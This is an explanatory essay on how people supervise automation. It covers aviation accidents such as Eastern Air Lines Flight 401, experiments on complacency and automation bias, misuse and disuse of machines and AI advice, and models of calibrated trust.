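# Training people to supervise automation: trust, motivation and calibrated reliance

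## What does it mean to use automation as an aid?

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft at a set height, a controller keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature, and software picks out suspicious shadows on an X-ray. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define automation as any technology that selects or transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Most such systems still have a human supervisor, or operator, who watches the machine, checks its output and steps in when something goes wrong. The usual advice to supervisors is to treat the machine as a helper, letting it do part of the work while they continue to check it.

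Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center gave an early and explicit version of this advice for aviation in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). Cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate almost anything in a cockpit, and airlines had good reasons to do so. Investigators blamed human error for more than half of aircraft accidents, and fuel was so expensive that a 3% saving could have raised one large American carrier's profits by 23%. Wiener and Curry accepted these benefits but doubted that machines could remove human error. They argued that the question had become whether engineers should automate a function, and that cockpit automation might already have gone past its best point. They published the paper again that October in the journal *Ergonomics*.

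### From pilot to monitor

A pilot who holds 2,000 feet by hand reads the altimeter, moves the control column and reads the altimeter again. Checking is part of flying by hand, and a pilot who stops soon drifts off altitude. Once the autopilot takes over, the pilot reads the altimeter only to see whether the autopilot is working, which it nearly always is. Wiener and Curry describe the operator's new role as "a monitor and supervisor", and they ask whether someone in that role detects failures better or worse than someone at the controls.

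Wiener and Curry also point out that an alarm is a form of automation, because it does monitoring that a person would otherwise do. Automating control leaves the person to watch the machine, while automating monitoring has the machine watch the person or the process. A designer can use a lot of one and little of the other, so they drew the two as separate axes of a diagram. They wrote the typical problems in two opposite corners, and their discussion of landing systems and alarms supplies examples for the other two.

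| | Person controls | Machine controls |
|---|---|---|
| Machine monitors | Hand flying with automatic warnings | Boredom, complacency, erosion of competence |
| Person monitors | High workload, fatigue | Automatic landing, with pilots only watching |

Complacency here means checking a machine less than is warranted by how often it fails and how serious a failure would be. No corner of the diagram is safe, but Wiener and Curry did not oppose automation on either axis. They praised the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. Pilots complained about its false alarms, but the number of aircraft that flew into the ground fell sharply after Congress mandated the system in 1974.

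### The guidelines

The paper closes with fifteen guidelines, most of them for designers. Wiener (1993) reprinted them in a slightly different order in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*. A system should be easy to understand, so that operators notice when it misbehaves. It should do the job the way its users want; some older autopilots rocked the wings so much when following ground beacons that pilots left that feature off from coast to coast. It should tolerate different styles of use and let people check what they have typed in, since many apparent failures of automation are set-up errors. Where automation leaves people with too little to do, designers should add duties that matter to the main task and avoid make-work. Alarms should seldom be false, should show what triggered them and how urgent the problem is, and should let operators quickly check whether they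 are right.

Two of Wiener and Curry's 1980 guidelines concern the operator's own conduct. Monitoring is a necessary part of the job, they wrote, but it generally comes second to tasks that events force on the operator, such as responding to a radio call or a warning light. A busy operator is therefore likely to drop monitoring first, so designers should keep peaks of demand low enough to leave time for it. Ideally the machine would detect that an operator is overloaded and take on some of the work, but in most complex systems a computer can hardly detect overload (a claim that later research has tested). Operators have to judge this for themselves, so they need training and motivation to use automation as "an additional resource (i.e., as a helper)". The next guideline is that operators should be "trained, motivated, and evaluated to monitor effectively".

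Using automation and monitoring it belong together, because every task an operator hands to a machine becomes one more thing to watch. Wiener and Curry mention evaluation only in their sentence on monitoring, and they do not explain why. A likely reason is that poor monitoring goes unnoticed until the machine fails, whereas an operator who never uses the autopilot looks overworked.

Wiener and Curry call for training in four of their fifteen guidelines and for motivation in two, but they give no method for training or motivating operators. They list how to keep operators alert to rare signals as an open research question.

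### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

Their example of a failure to monitor is a crash in the Florida Everglades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed the flight from the plane's recorders. Its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes the sequence of events almost second by second.

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down did not come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over dark, empty swamp. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then removed the light's lens assembly and jammed it while putting it back. The captain tried to help, and sent the second officer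 below the flight deck to look at the wheel through an optical sight.

As the captain gave that order, at 23:37:24, the aircraft lurched very slightly downwards. The NTSB thought it conceivable that the captain had pushed on the control column while turning to speak. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilots was in use, would switch off the function that held altitude. The autopilot would stay on in a mode called control wheel steering, which keeps the aircraft's pitch steady but does not hold its altitude. The only sign to the crew would be a small light and the letters "ALT" going out.

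About two minutes later the engines lost some power. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots had eased the throttles back on purpose, perhaps to correct the airspeed while relying on the autopilot to hold the altitude. The aircraft began to descend. At 23:40:38 a half-second chord sounded in the cockpit to signal that the aircraft was 250 feet off its selected altitude, and nobody remarked on it. A minute later a controller in Miami saw an altitude reading of 900 feet on the radar display and asked how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the ground seven seconds later. The crash killed 99 people, and two survivors later died of their injuries. The bulbs in the nose wheel indicator had burnt out. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the wheel had locked properly and the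 crew could have landed safely.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes. The crew had followed half of what Wiener and Curry would later advise by using the autopilot as an aid, engaging it to free themselves for an unexpected job. But the captain left out the other half, which was to assign someone to watch the flight. The NTSB saw a wider pattern in which crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable, and neglect basic supervision of the flight for whatever seems more pressing. Pilots' testimony suggested that they already depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected.

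Inattention was only part of the problem. Eastern did not let its pilots use control wheel steering in service, so they had little experience of it, and this crew did not know how light a push would change the flight path. According to the FAA account, Eastern's version of the altitude alert also suppressed a flashing amber light below 2,500 feet, which left the chord as the only warning. Wiener and Curry write in their short summary that the autopilot disengaged, but the NTSB found that it was still on and that for the last 255 seconds it was steering the heading the crew had chosen. Losing only the altitude hold is probably harder to notice than losing the whole autopilot.

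The accident prompted remedies in both equipment and training. The NTSB urged the FAA to speed up its rule on ground proximity warning systems, which alert crews when they are flying too close to the ground. Airlines adopted crew resource management, which trains crews to divide duties so that someone always flies the aircraft. The FAA counts Flight 401 among the accidents that led to this training.

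### Trust, reliance and workload

Trust is a person's belief that the automation will do its job in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the machine's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See define trust more strictly, as an attitude built on beliefs, and distinguish it from behaviour because other factors also affect whether a person acts on that trust. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to set it up or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload, the demand of the tasks relative to the person's capacity at that moment, can also raise or lower reliance while trust stays the same.

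Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse, or over-reliance, is relying on automation when it is wrong or unfit for the task. Disuse, or under-reliance, is rejecting or ignoring automation that would have helped. Flight 401 arguably involved both. The crew left the altitude to an autopilot that was no longer holding it. The controller had a correct reading of 900 feet but reasonably discounted it, because the radar equipment sometimes showed false altitudes for up to three sweeps. Telling the controller to trust machines less would have been the wrong advice. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) report in *A Framework of Automation Use* that research has found that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

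### Aid or replacement

The same device can be an aid or a replacement, depending largely on what its user continues to do. Someone who uses an autopilot as an aid still checks it against the altimeter, while someone who has let it become a replacement looks at the altimeter only after an alarm.

Decisions can shift in the same way. Wiener and Curry discuss the choice of an alternative airport when an aircraft has to divert, which depends on weather, runway length, maintenance, fuel prices and other factors. A computer could list the options for the captain to weigh, or it could recommend the best one. Wiener and Curry leave open which design is better. The captain makes the final choice in both, but with the second could easily just approve the recommendation.

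Using automation as an aid also depends on what the person can do without it. According to *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), when automation fails, an operator who has learned to rely on it must detect the failure, understand the situation and then recover, often in very little time. Anyone who can no longer do this has no real choice about relying on the machine, and these skills may fade without practice.

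Replacement is sometimes the right design. Airliners carry a yaw damper, which stops the aircraft from swaying in an oscillation usually too fast for a pilot to correct, and Wiener and Curry do not object to letting it work without the pilot's involvement. Problems arise when a device is officially an aid but people treat it as a replacement. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) describes how this happens gradually. Airlines installed altitude alerts and take-off configuration warnings as a second line of defence in case a pilot missed a step in a procedure. After years of dependable service the warnings had in practice become the first line, although nobody had decided to replace the pilots' check. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas the crews apparently did not check their aircraft's configuration before take-off, as their procedures required, and the warning that should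 have caught the omission failed to sound. Billings says only that reliance on the warnings may have affected the crews' behaviour. In 2013 a working group on flight-deck automation, which Gawron cites, concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene.

### What designers leave behind

All of this assumes that a person can do the supervisor's job if properly prepared for it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about process plants. She describes designers who think operators are unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of jobs with little support for any of them. Broadly, the operator must check that the automatic system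 is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone who can.

Operators tend to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual after a long period of using less. Monitoring the computer is also difficult. It was installed because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge does not expect willpower to help much, because in vigilance experiments even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made overall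 performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

If Bainbridge is right, there is a limit to how well people can monitor, and training and motivation cannot remove it. This is a stronger claim than Wiener and Curry made. They thought monitoring was difficult but asked for more effort at it. Bainbridge still saw value in training, and suggested that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in it. Wiener moved some way toward Bainbridge's view. In an article written after the destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, Wiener argued that the "time-honored recommendation" to use people as monitors of automatic devices needed rethinking, and that designers should bring people back into a more active role in control, with computers to support their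 decisions.

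## What mistakes do people make when they rely on automation?

Bainbridge based her doubts about human monitoring on process plants and older vigilance experiments. In the 1990s psychologists began to test monitoring more directly by giving people a machine that sometimes failed and counting how many failures they caught. People missed failures that were in plain view, and they followed advice that their own instruments contradicted. Other researchers found that people also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine that would have helped them.

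### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Misuse and disuse are two of the four terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997, along with use and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. For example, according to Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design*, some pilots disengage the autopilot and fly by hand to keep up their skills.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 is a standard case of misuse. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on its intended course while the ship drifted many miles away. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours and took no notice of nearby boats, lights on the shore or a change in the colour of the water that signals shoals. The designers are partly to blame,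 because the chart did not show how good its data were.

Lee and See give paper mills as an example of disuse. Some operators there rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Automation had moved operators from the plant floor into control rooms, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells that many had used to judge the process. This may help explain why some preferred their own methods.

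Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without enough regard for how this affects the people who work with it. Lee and Seppelt describe cargo ships and tankers that can sail with a crew of 8 to 12, where 30 to 40 were needed four decades earlier. Owners cut the crew because automation does much of the work on the open ocean. But port activities, the hardest part of the voyage, still need people, and they become more difficult with fewer aboard. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse. For instance, a short-handed crew has less time to check the ship's position by other means.

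These labels are easier to apply after an accident than before it, because operators often cannot know in advance that a machine will be wrong. Someone who checks a good instrument as often as its reliability warrants will still occasionally miss a failure, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Experimenters partly avoid this problem by giving comparable groups the same task and changing only how the machine behaves.

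### Failures that people miss

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

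For some people, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. High reliability cannot fully explain this, since some of the constant routines had low reliability. A likely reason is that people with a constant routine formed a view of its reliability and stopped updating it, while people with a changing routine had reason to keep monitoring it.

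Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had nothing to do except monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, and equally well whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable, so the failures were visible enough to detect. People missed them when they also had to track a target and manage fuel, which fits Wiener and Curry's view that monitoring is the first thing a busy operator drops. This result also distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, in which people with no other task detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch.

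### Wrong advice that people follow

The 1993 experiments had no group working without automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick included such a group in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail. They gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a computer. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Each student faced 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

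Half the students had an automated aid that displayed an instruction when an event occurred. The instruction was correct for 88 of the events. For six others the aid displayed nothing, and for another six its instruction contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always right.

The design separates two errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, and a commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. Both are forms of automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for information themselves. The averages per student were as follows.

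| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not report | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No prompts |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Some later summaries misreport these results. The 65% is the share of wrong prompts that students followed, not the share of students who followed them. Nearly all the students followed at least one. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) gives rates of 55% for omissions and almost 100% for commissions, which seem to come from an earlier experiment with airline pilots.

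The aided students did better overall, though people cite the experiment as a warning. They averaged 88.67, while a student who obeyed every prompt and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The aided students caught some of the aid's errors but made nearly as many of their own when it was right, so their supervision barely raised their score.

Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious each kind of error is. The aided students got about 11 more routine events right than the unaided students, but about six fewer of the 12 events where the aid failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 had been twice as serious as a mistake on a routine event, the students would have been better off without the aid.

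Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the errors very well, since the students thought on average that it reported about 81% of events, when it reported 94%. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer. (Skitka describes this last relationship the other way round in the text, but the correlations in the report's table are negative.) The students answered the questionnaire after the task, so their answers cannot show whether a belief caused the errors.

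Students with little at stake may be poor stand-ins for professionals. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which the same researchers had pilots fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. The main alerting display then gave a false fire message, and almost all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

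Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. They tend to work less hard when they share a job, and they may treat the computer as a colleague. They may also defer to a computer as they would to an authority, especially if they think it is smarter than they are.

### Attention as a common cause

Psychologists first studied complacency and automation bias separately, treating complacency as a failure to monitor and automation bias as a shortcut in decision-making. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and argued that the two mistakes overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention.

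In one model, how closely an operator tends to check a machine depends partly on the person and partly on the machine, including how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the work it does. This tendency matters most when the operator has other tasks that compete with checking the raw data. The operator then looks at the data less often, or looks without taking it in.

When an operator skips a check and the machine is right, the operator saves some effort and nothing bad happens. After many such experiences the operator checks even less, and each skipped check makes the next one easier to skip. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this as learned carelessness. The habit grows out of a long series of correct outputs and can develop without the operator deciding to stop monitoring.

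Eventually the machine fails when the operator knows less about the situation than the displays could have shown. The operator makes an omission error if the machine fails silently, and may make a commission error if it gives wrong advice. The model also contains a correction, because an operator who notices the failure will probably trust the machine less and check it more. But when a machine is reliable, operators have far more chances to learn to skip checks than to learn to make them.

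The strongest support for attention as the common cause is the 1993 finding that people with no other task caught failures well. The attention model also helps to explain why people still follow a machine they know is fallible, since knowing this does not ensure that they look at the relevant gauge at the right moment.

The 1999 experiment is harder to explain as a shift of attention. If the aided students had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the unaided students. Skitka found no significant difference in tracking, and the two groups reported equal effort. Perhaps the aided students didn't put the attention they saved to good use, or perhaps reading the prompts used it up.

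Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause for errors that have several. They looked at omission errors with alerting systems, partly through a case study in health care. For example, a doctor reading an X-ray with software that marks suspicious areas might miss a tumour by not searching the unmarked areas. Or the doctor might see a faint shadow, feel unsure about it, and take the lack of a mark as evidence that it is harmless. Urging the doctor to search harder would not prevent this second error. Alberdi et al. warn that training and procedural changes, the usual responses to over-reliance, do not address all of its causes.

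### The first failure of a reliable machine

Experimenters make laboratory machines fail often so that they have enough failures to count, but machines in service may run for months without failing. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied automation that seldom failed and found that people monitored it less well as it became more reliable. People who trusted the system more also tended to monitor it worse.

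If each check takes five seconds and the machine is wrong once in 100 outputs, an operator who checks everything finds an error about every eight minutes of checking. If the machine is wrong once in 10,000 outputs, finding an error takes about 14 hours of checking, and each check before then seems wasted.

If errors become 100 times rarer and each does 100 times as much damage, checking is worth as much as before, but errors remind the operator to check only a hundredth as often. People learn from experience how often a machine fails, but they can't learn from it how bad a failure would be until one happens.

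An operator who has never seen a machine fail may also not know what to look for. On the Royal Majesty, the failed system produced a normal-looking chart. Lee and Seppelt add that people detect disturbances faster if they have much experience running the process, and that long periods of only monitoring it can weaken their sense of how it should behave.

A more reliable machine can be safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs and its supervisor misses a fifth of them, which leaves two. A better machine makes one error in 1,000 outputs, and its supervisor misses such errors four times out of five, which leaves an average of 0.8 missed errors per 1,000 outputs. The better machine still does less harm. But it is dangerous to remove other safeguards on the assumption that the supervisor will catch rare errors as reliably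 as frequent ones.

### Ignoring a machine that is right

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They trace many false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the danger is present, *h* the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of safe occasions on which it sounds anyway. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

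*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When a danger is rare, even an alarm that seems accurate can be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of dangers and sounds on only 1% of safe occasions. If the danger is present on one occasion in 10,000, only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises this to about one in 11, but a designer can usually do that only by making the alarm less sensitive, so that it misses more real dangers.

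An operator who ignores the first of these alarms will be right 99 times out of 100. Whether that counts as disuse depends on how long a check takes and what happens if the alarm is genuine. When a check is quick and the danger is serious, ignoring the alarm is a mistake even if it is nearly always false. This supports Wiener and Curry's guideline that operators should be able to check an alarm quickly.

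An operator can disuse and misuse the same device at the same time. Lee and Seppelt distinguish between responding to a signal and depending on a machine to do a job. An operator may stop reacting to an alarm because it sounds so often, yet still take its silence to mean that all is well.

People also avoid using a machine after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues called algorithm aversion. According to Qadir and Mumtaz's summary of their work, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after watching both make the same error. In those experiments, published in 2015, many people chose a human forecaster over an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. Lee and Seppelt report that trust often stays low after a period of poor performance, even when the automation is working well again.

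Dietvorst's participants were put off an algorithm by seeing it make errors, but Skitka's students kept following an aid they had seen fail. This may be because Dietvorst's participants made a deliberate choice between two forecasters, while the students received prompts in the middle of another task, when following them took less effort than checking. Someone might well refuse to buy a system and still follow its prompts on a busy day.

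### When reviewers know that an AI made the recommendation

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether reviewers correct an AI more severely than a colleague, as they might if people dislike algorithms that make errors. The study involved 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. A checklist showed which of the five answer elements were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

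The mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers had work that deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and others had work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the mark to a human colleague or an AI. They then measured the gap between each teacher's own mark and the fair one, which would be three points for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged.

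Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. The average gap left after correction was about 1.6 points for marks attributed to the AI and 1.4 for those attributed to a colleague. After adjustment for differences between teachers and counties, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. In this experiment, teachers therefore relied too much on the AI's harsh marks, and there was no reliable sign that they over-corrected the AI. A large part of the original error remained under both labels, even with the checklist on the page.

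Teachers deferred to the AI even though they distrusted it. Rigissa Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, but that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

The reason is less certain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that severity makes an AI seem competent, and they attribute much of the effect to teachers' beliefs about its ability. This explanation fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even when the marks were harsh. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the grading and describe their analysis as suggestive. The effect seemed stronger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but some of these differences were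 uncertain.

### Which mistake is more common?

No meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether people rely on machines too much or too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers have studied under-reliance less, although it can do as much harm. Many experiments could not have detected under-reliance. For example, Goulas and colleagues showed teachers only wrong marks, so no teacher could reject a correct one.

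Some experiments have measured both errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They failed to use correct help in 3.9% of the cases where it was available, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The rate of under-reliance was more than twice as high, but the two rates cover different sets of cases, so they do not show which error lost the teams more points.

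The balance between misuse and disuse depends heavily on how accurate the machine is. Suppose it is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. A person who accepts all 50 of its errors and rejects just 6% of its correct outputs will make 50 mistakes of misuse and 57 of disuse. This person looks gullible if we compare the rates (100% and 6%), but slightly too sceptical if we count the mistakes. As machines improve, they leave fewer chances for misuse and more for disuse, although the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

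People's mistakes also depend on whether they have already formed their own view. Pilots and Skitka's students had to act on a message while doing something else, and they mostly followed it. Radiologists, who study an image themselves, seem to rely on automation too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

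The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. Both are based on the same image, so a misleading shadow can mislead both readings, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Something similar happened in the question-answering teams. When a team had the wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the rate of under-reliance on correct help rose to 64.5%. The teams were relying on an AI that confirmed their mistake instead of one that could have corrected it.

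Skill also affects how much people rely on automation. Qadir and Mumtaz conclude that novices tend to rely too much on AI and experts too little. The question-answering teams partly support this, since a strong team relied too little, a weak team relied too much, and teams of middling skill struck the best balance. But experts can also rely too much, as the pilots who shut down an engine and the teachers who let harsh marks stand did. Expertise probably protects people best when they have the time and inclination to use it.

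A person can rely both too little and too much on the same prediction. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. They also put less effort into checking the facts when the AI was confident. Telling them to trust the AI more might have corrected the weight they gave it, but it could also have made them put even less effort into checking.

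## When does trust match what a machine can do, and how is that measured?

Telling people to trust a machine more, or less, only helps if someone knows how much trust the machine deserves. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do in the current situation. In a 2004 review, Lee and See tried to specify what this match involves, and later researchers have borrowed many of their terms.

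### Grounds for trust

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, such as how often an autopilot has held its altitude. Process is how the machine works, including which instruments it reads and what it does with the readings. Purpose is what its designers intended it to do. An operator who understands the process may see that conditions have become too difficult for the machine before its performance declines.

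Trust that rests on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. The officers of the Royal Majesty based their trust on a long record of good performance, but they did not know that the process behind the chart had changed.

People often have to decide whether to trust a machine before it has any record. Lee and See describe a 1996 experiment in which Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray gave operators a written description of what the automation was for. The operators trusted it highly from the start, apparently on faith, and only later based their trust on its dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. This result counts against the idea that trust develops in a fixed sequence of stages, but counts less against Lee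 and See's view that it develops from whatever information people have.

Some of that information has little to do with the machine's abilities. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when its advice came with detailed pictures. In another, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They also suggest that a simple machine may sometimes be better than a more capable one that operators cannot understand.

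### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Trust can exceed the machine's capability, as on the Royal Majesty, or fall short of it, as in the paper mills.

Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a hospital replaces software that reads 70% of scans correctly with software that reads 95% correctly, and a doctor's estimate of the software's accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. The doctor trusted the old software too much and trusts the new software too little. The doctor's trust has low resolution because the estimate rose only 3 points when accuracy rose 25.

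Specificity is whether people trust the right part of a machine at the right time. The crew of Flight 401 trusted the autopilot as a whole, when they needed to trust it to hold the heading but doubt that it would hold the altitude. The crew of the Royal Majesty were right to trust the ship's chart until the satellite signal failed, but they trusted it just as much afterward.

Good calibration on average can hide poor specificity. Suppose a camera system identifies 98% of vehicles correctly by day and 70% at night, with equal numbers of vehicles in each period. A supervisor who believes it is right 84% of the time is correct on average, but will probably check too much by day and too little at night, when most of the errors occur.

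### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee had already studied how trust changes over time, in experiments with Neville Moray published in 1992. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10. The experimenters introduced faults that made the plant depart from the operator's settings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings. With the coefficients multiplied out, it is

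*T*ₜ = 0.57*T*ₜ₋₁ − 0.74*F*ₜ + 0.30*F*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062*P*ₜ − 0.013*P*ₜ₋₁.

*T* is trust, *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and *F* is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (an average error of 15%) to 4 (35%). The subscript *t* marks the current trial and *t*−1 the one before. Trust changes gradually because the first term carries over 57% of the previous rating.

A fault of the largest size lasting one trial immediately lowers trust by about 3 points if performance stays the same. One trial later, trust is still half a point lower than it would have been without the fault, and after another trial it is about 0.3 points lower. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling until it is about 4.1 points down. In practice, a fault also tends to reduce performance, and each 10 points of lost performance immediately lowers trust by another 0.6 points.

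The equation therefore describes trust that falls sharply after a single fault and recovers fairly quickly, with a small part of the loss taking longer to fade. It cannot describe permanent damage, because the effect of any past fault eventually shrinks to nothing. Yet Lee and See report that trust in these experiments did not recover fully when the automation became reliable again. They suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic controller work, so they could not learn that it had improved.

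This feedback can push people to extremes. An operator who starts out slightly doubtful may leave the controller off, learn nothing about it and stay doubtful. A slightly more trusting operator switches it on, sees it work and comes to trust it more. This operator may also watch it less, and so miss occasional faults that would have lowered trust. Muir and Moray (1996) found that people monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators monitored untrusted automation more often.

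According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large but constant one. That makes sense if an operator can correct for the constant fault, for example by setting a pump 10% low when it always delivers 10% too much. In studies they cite, trust dropped steeply when reliability fell below 90%, 70% or 60%, depending on the study, so there is no general threshold. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar but independent ones, so people can evidently limit their distrust to the part that failed when they can see which one it is.

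These numbers should not be applied directly to a cockpit. Raeth and Reising note that Lee and Moray's participants were inexperienced and that the plant ran much more slowly than a military flight.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

An operator chooses between the machine and working by hand, so the choice depends on confidence in their own skill as well as trust in the machine. In a second model, published in 1994, Lee and Moray related the use of automatic control to trust minus self-confidence, along with the operator's previous use of automation and general bias for or against it. Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 7 out of 10, but one rates their own skill at 9 and the other at 5. The first will lean towards manual control and the second towards the machine.

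Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did, because it was modelled on the participants' own behaviour. In another experiment, errors by a navigation aid put drivers off more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Showing operators how well a machine performs will not correct their reliance on it if they misjudge how well they perform themselves.

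How well trust predicts reliance varies widely between studies. In Lee's experiments, a model built on trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about people's trust in an AI and their intention to rely on it accounted for only 18% of the variation in how much they followed its advice (a correlation of 0.43). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Lee followed the same operators over many trials and allowed for their self-confidence and biases, whereas the newer study used one attitude score to predict differences between people.

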